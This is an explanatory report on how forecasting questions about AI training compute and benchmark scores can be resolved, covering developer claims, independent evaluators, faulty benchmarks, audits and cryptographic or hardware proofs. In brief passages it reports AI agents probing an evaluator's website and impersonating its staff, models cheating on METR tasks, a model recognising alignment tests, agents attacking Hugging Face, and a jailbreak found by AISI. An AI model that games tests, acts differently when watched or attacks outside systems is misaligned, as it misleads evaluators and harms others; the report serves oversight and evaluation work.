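An estimate of a company's computing capacity can settle a question if the threshold is far from the estimate. For example, "Did OpenAI use more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025?" can fairly safely be resolved as yes, because Epoch's entire estimated range is above a million. Questions about a company's total compute spending are safer still once the company publishes accounts. Reported training compute can also settle questions about openly documented models such as Llama 3.1 405B, unless the threshold is within about a fifth of the reported figure.

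Evidence on capacity can also rule out very large runs. At the same 40% of peak, all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have taken more than four years to reach 10²⁹ FLOP, the upper end of the Metaculus forecast described earlier. A judge could therefore have answered no to a question about whether OpenAI would pass that figure by the end of 2025, without a statement from the company.

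RAND's threshold of 10²⁷ is much harder for outsiders to check. Each of the five developers had enough chips to reach it in less than two months, so their chip totals don't show whether any of them did. Outsiders also can't tell which closed model took the most compute, or how much of that compute went into reinforcement learning. The developer has those records, and the AI Office can ask for them in some cases, but a forecaster has to wait for the developer or the office to publish a number.

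## Does testing by independent evaluators settle the matter?

Several organisations regularly run benchmarks on other companies' models, so a question writer who distrusts developers' scores can name one of these organisations as the resolution source. The developer then no longer runs the test, but it may have paid for the benchmark's problems, and it usually decides who gets access to the model and when.

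### Who runs the tests

Epoch AI is a nonprofit. Most of its money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, though OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch publishes its prompts, code and scores. It often tests models that are already on sale, but it and METR both tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

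ARC Prize is also a nonprofit, and AI labs are among its donors. Five of them became sponsors in November 2025, when it was raising money for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize promises that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab's results.

Artificial Analysis is a company. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, it runs every benchmark in those indexes itself instead of copying developers' scores.

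The nonprofit METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often test models before release. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and it can be incomplete. In April 2026 AISI took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but AISI could not properly test the final version, a limitation that Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticised. Customers may therefore get a different model from the one a government examined.

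### Hidden problems and ARC Prize's rules

Evaluators try to stop developers from training on a test by keeping some of its problems secret, in a held-out set. A program called icecuber solved 39% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 17% of a held-out set, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The held-out tasks may have been somewhat harder, but another system scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the held-out ones.

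ARC Prize now tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, in five steps:

1. It chooses a model, normally one that the public can use, from a company with revenue of more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with so many customers is under pressure to make its models generally useful, which discourages tuning for one benchmark.
2. The developer agrees not to keep any data from the test.
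3. ARC Prize writes a public configuration file with the model's reasoning level and token limit. It leaves web search off, because a search could leak the tasks.
4. It runs the test once, at a cost of no more than $10,000.
5. It publishes the score within 30 days of finishing, or within 30 days of the model's release if it tested the model early.

The second step relies on trust, since ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. ARC Prize admits that some may leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked, or that models have become better at unfamiliar puzzles.

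AI agents, as well as developers, can threaten the secrecy of hidden test problems. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists three incidents in October 2026 in which AI agents, during another organisation's evaluation, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch says the agents reached no private data.

ARC Prize runs the test only once, so its scores are less precise than some developers' scores. If a model averages 85% on 100 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can be up to 3.6 points, by the binomial formula. Anthropic, by contrast, averaged 25 runs of a 500-task test for Claude Opus 4.6. The outside professors on ARC Prize's academic panel can't correct for this, because they review the policy and not each result.

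The spending cap could exclude the most expensive systems. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says o3's early scores of 76% and 88% cost about $200 and $20,000 per task. At those rates, 100 tasks would cost $20,000 and $2 million, both over the cap. But ARC Prize seems to apply the cap flexibly, since its two best-known runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000 and $26,000. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the written policy whether ARC Prize will test an expensive model.

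### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns them all and can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold.

Epoch disclosed this late. Its contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's record score on December 20. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a footnote to its paper, but did not mention that the company owned the problems or could see the answers.

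Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying, and most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch admits its contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

When OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch had not finished the held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

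The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even this set would not be hidden enough, because OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. He has a point, since a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them, or train a model on similar problems. But that would take deliberate effort, whereas a file of solutions could get into the training data by accident.

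The arrangement matters most for questions about which company's model is best at FrontierMath, because OpenAI can study problems that its competitors have never seen. It also limits outside checks on Epoch AI, because another evaluator can't repeat its tests unless OpenAI gives written permission to share the problems.

On the other hand, Epoch is free to test any model and publish the result. OpenAI's funding didn't stop Epoch from publishing a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced.

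### Mistakes in the tests

Epoch AI later found that many of FrontierMath's problems were faulty. On May 11, 2026, it warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human reviewers checked the problems, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12 with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

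Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while rankings stayed broadly the same. A model normally gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the old scores had a hidden upper limit below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for Tier 4. When Epoch uses old scores in its index, it rescales them so that the highest possible score counts as 100%.

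Applying the same adjustment to the 2025 forecasts changes how accurate they look. Dividing the AI Digest survey's outcome of 40.7% by the 57% of problems that were sound gives about 71%. The median forecast of 40%, which had looked almost perfect, would then have been about 31 points too low. On Manifold, the outcome would have moved from the 40–45% band to the band for 65% or more, which traders had thought about three times as likely.

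This correction is rough, because a model may have got credit on some faulty problems, and better-informed forecasters would also have started from higher scores. The original resolution was correct under the rules, which named Epoch's published result, but a correct resolution can still mislead people about what models could do.

The correction also affects Manifold's 2026 question about Tier 4, since its rules accept an updated version of the test. The best score in December 2025 was 18.8%, according to Manifold, or about 31% after the same adjustment. Roughly 12 points of any gain over the year would therefore come from correcting the test.

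SWE-bench Verified had similar faults. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model failed all of those and solved everything else, it would score about 84%, yet the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. (The real ceiling is less strict, because a solution can happen to match what a faulty test expects. A model that saw the original fix during training is more likely to produce such a match.)

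OpenAI had some interest in discrediting a benchmark that Anthropic often puts first in its announcements. But the benchmark's problems and tests are public, so others can examine the same faults. Most of FrontierMath's problems are secret, which protects the test from memorisation but makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Epoch's account of what was wrong.

An independent evaluator who runs a faulty test perfectly will still publish a misleading score. The developer's score will be misleading too, and the two scores may agree closely because both used the same answer key.

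### METR's changing time horizons

Evaluators also change how they calculate a result. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) at 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 it introduced a new set of tasks, on which the model's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

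Although Claude Opus 4.5 itself did not change, a question on whether its estimated time horizon was above five hours would have resolved no at the end of 2025 and yes in February. By April, the question would have resolved no again if the correction had lowered that estimate by more than about 6%.

METR had a more difficult choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. METR gave three values, depending on how it counted the cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, the highest more than 20 times the lowest.

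If a question had used Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours as its threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far below it by one count and far above it by the other two. METR was open about the problem, but a judge who needs a yes or no still has to pick one of the numbers. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

### A new method for the Epoch Capabilities Index

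Some forecasters avoid relying on a single benchmark by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many of them. It treats models somewhat like students who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope.

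The numbers themselves have no natural scale, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places the others relative to them:

index = 150 + 20 × (model − GPT-5) / (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

where each name stands for that model's capability before scaling. New results can therefore change a model's index even if nobody has tested it again. Suppose a model has an index of 169, the value Cotra forecast for the best model of 2026. If fresh data made the gap between the two reference models 5% smaller, and left this model's lead over GPT-5 unchanged, its index would rise to 170.

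That change would affect Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which has answer bands five points wide, with a boundary at 170. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a model's score can cover much of a band. Before the latest change of method, Epoch gave o1 an index of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

On November 4, 2026, with less than two months of the Manifold question left, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark together. Epoch said this gave better-justified margins of error and made it possible to compare models directly. The index had also grown from 37 benchmarks to 59 since the question was written.

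Manifold's rules already required the judge to use Epoch's latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch changed its method or benchmarks. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the judge may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. These rules make an answer more likely, but traders have had to predict Epoch's statistical decisions as well as AI progress.

Epoch's current method might leave out an extremely strong model. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything could not enter the index until harder tests were available.

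The index is also not fully independent of developers, because Epoch AI uses scores they reported for 14 of the 59 benchmarks. Most of these 14 are old and easy, so they probably have little effect on the newest models' index scores, but they include Cybench. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores. It expects its own tests and outside leaderboards to reduce this bias, because they report a model's score whether it is good or bad.

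### Sources that stop publishing

An independent source can disappear while a question is open. In 2025, Meta closed Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. Any open question that named one of its leaderboards as the only source then had no source for its answer. A judge could have used the last saved copy, which would miss later results, or searched for the best score elsewhere, which would change the question.

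Government testers can lose their permission to publish or their access to models. In June 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #172* that the US government had told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing evaluations. That autumn, thezvi wrote in *AI #188* that the White House was "actively cutting off" the UK's AISI. A forecasting question that depended on either institute could go unresolved for political reasons, even if the developer was willing to cooperate.

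Smaller changes can also remove a result. ARC Prize reserves the right to take old models off its leaderboard. If a question settles on what the page shows on December 31, a record published in June might be gone.

### Models that outsiders test late or never

Evaluators can't test everything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the organisation tends to test leading models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. The gaps rarely matter for a question about the best score by any model, but they matter much more for questions about small open models or the best model from a particular country.

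ARC Prize's revenue rule would exclude most university projects and young companies from its standard tests. They can submit open-source systems to a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize verifies only a few of them. It also requires a system's public and semi-private scores to agree within a set margin, 10 points for ARC-AGI-1. Icecuber's scores differ by 22 points, so it would have failed that check.

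The delay between a model's release and its score can also change how a question resolves. If a developer released a model on December 15, ARC Prize could publish the result as late as January 14 under its 30-day rule, too late for a question that closed on December 31. Manifold's rules for the Epoch index give the judge discretion to count a model released in 2026 but tested later.

Developers sometimes publish scores before outsiders can use the model, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026, Epoch promised scores for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected FrontierMath "shortly". That month, the White House used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, as thezvi described in *AI #173*. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, the government approved early customers one by one, according to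 Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

The largest gap in independent testing is models that companies use only internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, which gave METR unusually deep access. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. METR could take some of these models into account, but Anthropic redacted several of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions.

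Even if an evaluator tests an unreleased model, the public may never see the score. ARC Prize counts its deadline for such models from the day of release, so there is no deadline if the developer cancels the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. An independent leaderboard can therefore show the best score by a model that outsiders have tested, but it may understate the best score that any model can reach.

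### How an evaluator's errors differ from a developer's

An evaluator usually gains little if a particular model does well, so its errors don't consistently favour one company, but they can still shift every score in the same direction. FrontierMath's faulty answers made all models look worse, and leaked problems would make many of them look better. Such errors matter more for a forecasting question with a fixed threshold than for one about which model is best.

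Evaluators also tend to be more open about their errors. Epoch reported how many problems it had changed, and METR published all three values for GPT-5.6 Sol. But disclosure is not guaranteed, as the late news of OpenAI's funding shows, and it often comes too late to help forecasters. Epoch released the corrected FrontierMath more than five months after the 2025 questions closed.

The earlier example with invented numbers, in which a model had a 30% chance of truly passing a threshold, gives a sense of how much independence can help. Suppose an independent evaluator makes errors equally often in both directions, reporting the wrong result 10% of the time. The chance of a yes resolution is then:

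0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

With the developer as the source, 42.5% of questions resolved yes. The evaluator's figure is much closer to the true 30%, and about one yes in five would be false instead of one in three. But the evaluator would miss 10% of true passes, twice as many as the developer. Over many questions the evaluator is the better source, because 10% of its resolutions would be wrong, compared with 15.5% of the developer's. On a single question with a score near the threshold, an honest mistake in the answer key harms a forecaster as much as a developer's exaggeration does.

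## What would audits and technical proofs add?

An evaluator that tests a model through the same online service as customers can see the model's answers but not much else. It can't tell how many times the developer ran the benchmark before announcing a score, whether the service is running the announced model, or how much compute went into training. To find out, outsiders need either access to the developer's records or some proof of what its computers did.

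The table lists five forms of assurance, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of assurance | What it shows | What it leaves open | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings and logs | How the developer says it ran the test | Runs that it left out | None | Staff time |
| An outsider watches the run | That this run gave this score | Earlier runs and the choice of settings | A place at the test | Probably a few days' work |
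| An outsider runs the test before release | The score under the outsider's settings | Whether customers get the same model | The unreleased model | $300,000–600,000 for a safety assessment |
| An outsider inspects internal records | Whether past runs and compute records match the claims | Anything the company hides well | Logs, documents and staff | $1 million or more |
| Attestation by hardware or cryptography | That a given model did a given computation | Whether the test was any good | Special hardware or software | About 50 to over 1,000 times normal computing costs so far |

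Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the dollar figures in *Frontier AI Auditing* and call them loose estimates. The figures are for safety audits, which cover far more than one benchmark, so ARC Prize's cap of $10,000 per test is a better guide to the price of a single score. The order is also rough, because a cryptographic proof is very hard to fake but covers only one computation, whereas an inspector can look for runs that the developer never mentioned.

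### Logs and witnesses

Logs are most useful when a model can cheat on a test. In METR's tests, GPT-5.4's raw success rate implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, which they could not have learned from the success rate alone.

OpenAI describes this case in its guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The playbook recommends that evaluators report the model, reasoning setting, tools and harness, the limits on tokens and attempts, and how they checked for cheating and memorised questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also applies to developers' own tests. It adds margins of error and conflicts of interest to the list, and advises evaluators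 to keep a large share of their test questions private.

Both documents cover test results, including benchmark scores, but neither covers training compute and neither is binding. Three months after OpenAI published its advice, its launch post for GPT-6 Astra included almost no details about the hallucination test, as the Stanford researchers complained.

An outsider who watches a run can confirm that the developer didn't invent the score. But the developer may have already run the test four times, and if the outsider saw only the best run, the score they confirm would be real but lucky. Developers could easily remove this doubt by announcing beforehand how many runs they will make and average.

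### Outsiders running the launch tests

A more ambitious proposal is for outside bodies to run every benchmark that appears in a launch announcement. The developer would give the outside body a nearly final model at least a week before release. That body would test the model with a standard harness, and also with the developer's own harness if the developer wished, then publish all the scores on launch day.

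This idea would help forecasters most directly of any in this section, because it covers ordinary coding and mathematics scores as well as safety tests. It would also prevent much of the confusion over ARC-AGI-3, where people compared scores from different harnesses. The main difficulty is that developers may still be changing a model in the week before launch, so the tester would have to confirm afterwards that customers got the model it tested.

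For a forecast about a released model's score, the final version is the right one to test. For safety, testing just before release is often too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, like the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

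### Inspecting the records

Brundage and colleagues describe how much an auditor could establish with different amounts of access. In an audit of a few weeks, the auditor tests the model but takes most of the company's statements on trust. In an audit of several months, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and look at records of how it allocates compute. The longer audit could catch a developer that published only its favourable results, but probably not one that concealed a whole training run.

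With several years of continuous access, an auditor might be able to confirm that a company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. That would settle most of RAND's question about 10²⁷ FLOP for that company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought such audits were not yet feasible but might be by early 2027 with enough investment.

The proposed audits would cover safety and security claims. The auditor would see much of the information needed to check a coding score or a compute figure, but checking them would not be the audit's purpose.

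### Committing to a model

Technical proofs usually begin with a commitment. In the simplest version, the developer runs the file of model weights (the parameters set in training) through a hash function and publishes the short string of characters it produces. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. Publishing the string therefore commits the developer to one exact model without revealing it.

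With such strings for both versions of o3, outsiders could have seen in April 2025 that the released model was not the one OpenAI had announced in December. But a string doesn't show how well a model performs, so the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave to connect the string to a score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement is "the model I committed to gives this result on your questions", and the secret is the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose these steps:

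1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The auditor then chooses the test questions.
3. The developer runs the model and commits to the intermediate results, which have to satisfy a very long list of equations if the calculation is correct.
4. The two sides use random numbers to combine these equations into a few short ones. If any intermediate result were false, the short equations would almost certainly fail.
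5. The auditor checks the short equations, which takes less than half a second.

Making the proof takes much longer. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separately timed operations to get these times, so a complete proof might take longer. The chip they used could run the 13-billion-parameter model on the same text in roughly a tenth of a second, so making the proof takes more than a thousand times as long as running the model.

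Earlier systems were slower still. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for the zkLLM system on a 7-billion-parameter model. It also presents a much faster method, in which the developer reveals only the values along one path through the network. The auditor can check these values in 12 milliseconds, but a small falsification elsewhere in the network would be more likely to go undetected.

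Proving a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would take about seven hours at Liang and colleagues' speed, if each question and answer fitted into 512 tokens. Most leading models now write far more than that before answering. *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, based on a separate proof for every token. This estimate may be too high, because one pass over the finished text gives the model's predictions at every position. However, the work of comparing tokens with each other grows with the square of the text's length, and it is already the largest part of the proof at 512 tokens.

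*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to cover DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. No one claims to cover a larger model. Proving each layer of a model separately, as in *NanoZK* (2026), may help with models of that size because the developer can use many machines at once. *NanoZK* reports proof sizes for layers up to 768 numbers wide, while the layers of Llama 3.1 405B are 16,384 wide.

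### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run a private test on a private model:

1. The enclave starts up with publicly known software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of what software is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
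3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The hardware signs a second statement, which ties the score to hashes of the model, the test and the marking software. The statement goes into a public log.

An enclave keeps each side's secrets from the other, so it could solve ARC Prize's problem of having to send hidden tasks to the developers' own servers.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an AI chip without an enclave. A benchmark of 500 tasks with 20,000 tokens each would cost $580 instead of $12. That is affordable, but at 1.84 tokens a second, a single machine would take about two months. They expect the ratio to fall from 48 to about five with AI chips that support enclaves. At the time, though, an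 enclave could not span several such chips, as the largest models would require.

The researchers also had to store the model's weights less precisely to fit it into the enclave's memory. This version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on an AI chip. They attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in context size. An attested score could therefore be genuine but several points lower than the score of the model that customers use.

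Users of an enclave have to trust the company that makes the hardware. In this experiment that was Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic. *OVIG* (2026) adds that researchers have recently found weaknesses in trusted hardware running AI workloads.

### What a valid proof leaves out

These methods show that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the test was fair. An enclave would have marked FrontierMath answers against the faulty answer key and signed the result. A developer could also run a test five times, make a valid proof for each run and publish only the best.

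A proof also doesn't show that the questions were new to the model. Liang and colleagues' method helps because the auditor chooses the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then can't tune the model to them. But if the auditor takes the questions from a public benchmark, the model may already have been trained on them. To avoid this, someone has to keep writing new questions, which is expensive.

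Agentic tests are harder to cover, because a proof of the model's own calculations says nothing about the harness, the containers or the grader.

### Proving a training-compute claim

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT method certifies how well a finished model performs, regardless of how the developer trained it, so it can't confirm a compute figure, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". An auditor has to examine the training run to check the compute.

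A full cryptographic proof of training is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Rerunning samples of the training is much cheaper. In *SciCheck* (2026), Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues describe a version of this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and records which data it used in between.
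2. After each pass through the data, it publishes a hash that commits it to these saved states.
3. The auditor picks some segments of the run at random.
4. The auditor repeats those segments and checks that the model ends up almost exactly where the developer said it did.

If the developer fabricated a share s of the segments and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least

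1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A developer who used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and claimed 10²⁷ would have to fabricate about 40% of the run. Ten checks would have at least a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of exposing this.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the method only on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, at most about a millionth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as repeating the training, mainly because the auditor also trained a model for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so at the same ratio the procedure would cost at least $735 million.

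The random checks account for most of the method's accuracy and cost little. Repeating ten segments out of 10,000 would cost about $490,000 for a run like Grok 4's, although the auditor would need a similar cluster of chips. Repeating a segment exactly is also difficult on systems optimised for speed, according to *OVIG*, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. Too much tolerance is risky, because researchers have forged the records for an earlier scheme for less than honest training would have cost.

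Audits and technical proofs can show that a developer did *at least* as much training as it claims. They could therefore support a "yes" on whether training compute passed a 10²⁷ threshold. A "no" is harder to support, because the auditor has to rule out training that the developer didn't disclose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests accounting for all of a company's chip time. Each job would get a certificate of the compute it used, and the certificates would have to add up to the total capacity of the company's chips. The accounts would need to be very complete. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days. If an auditor had certificates for 95% of a year's chip time, the missing 5% would be about 18 days, enough to hide the run.

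The auditor and the company would also have to agree on what to count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A similar difference at RAND's threshold could change how the forecast question resolves.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special processors that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total compute used to produce a set of weights. This would be especially useful for a model trained in several stages, but data centres would need new hardware.

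### What the promises and laws cover

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic started with METR in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove information such as customer data and details of the model's architecture.

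METR has unusually deep access, but forecasters will probably not get a compute figure from it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it considers some information, such as compute and training details, too commercially sensitive to publish. METR may see the compute figures, but its task is to assess risks.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of behaviour such as deception, according to its announcement of the pilot. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, but its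 assignment does not include measuring how much compute the run used, which forecasters would like to know.

Researchers criticised the limits on evaluators' access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Sam Altman's promise.

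The White House accord of September 29, signed by six technology companies, encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of "our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the assessment would not include a coding score.

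A company could comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU's voluntary code of practice without letting anyone check its score on SWE-bench Verified or its training compute. SB 53 makes the largest developers report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The EU code commits its signatories to outside evaluations, if they can find qualified evaluators.

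### Company accounts and crash tests

Checking training compute is similar to auditing a company's accounts. The hours in a training log have to be consistent with the number of chips, the electricity bills and the suppliers' invoices, and other companies hold copies of some of these records. Financial auditors check samples and sign an opinion on the accounts without publishing the underlying documents. An AI auditor could likewise state that training a model took more than 10²⁷ FLOP, specify which stages of training this includes, and keep the exact figure secret.

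The comparison with financial auditing works less well for benchmark scores, because AI has no detailed common rules for what counts as a proper harness or prompt, as accounting does for revenue. An auditor could confirm both of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on SWE-bench Verified, one with a shorter prompt and one with a longer prompt, but would have no basis for deciding which was official.

Crash tests are a closer match for benchmarks. Euro NCAP has rated new cars in Europe since 1997, using the same published tests for every manufacturer, and taking part is voluntary. Carmakers at first complained that no car could get the top rating, but Volvo achieved it within months. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years and warns people not to compare ratings from different periods, which is good practice for benchmarks too.

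A developer that trains on benchmark questions may improve little except the score, whereas a carmaker that prepares for a crash test usually has to build a stronger car. A model may also behave differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, although it still answered correctly.

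Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, which has caused serious problems. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It approved Enron accounts that were badly misleading. US law has since barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a public board now inspects the auditors' work.

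AI evaluators have no such rules yet. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion.

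Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups fund Euro NCAP, and carmakers pay for some tests of their own cars. The launch-test proposal would similarly take money from developers, governments and donors, but would give developers no board seats. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers or from a fund run by a regulator, but find too little evidence to recommend one model. There is some evidence from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories than auditors chosen and paid by the factories.

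## How can a question be written so that an imperfect figure still settles it?

A question writer can decide in advance which figure counts and what happens if it is late, missing or revised, though this won't make a developer's figure more accurate. Metaculus already asks writers to plan for a source that stops publishing, and its *Question template* has a line for a primary and a secondary source. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of an AI forecasting service, tells writers to name the document that would prove the event.

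Neither Metaculus nor FutureSearch says how to treat a number that a company publishes about its own product. The closest guidance is in GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, which says that GJ Open doesn't generally trust Syria's official news agency but may accept it as a source for the Syrian government's announcements. The same distinction applies to AI developers, since a launch post is excellent evidence of what a developer announced but weaker evidence of what its model can do.

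### Specifying the test

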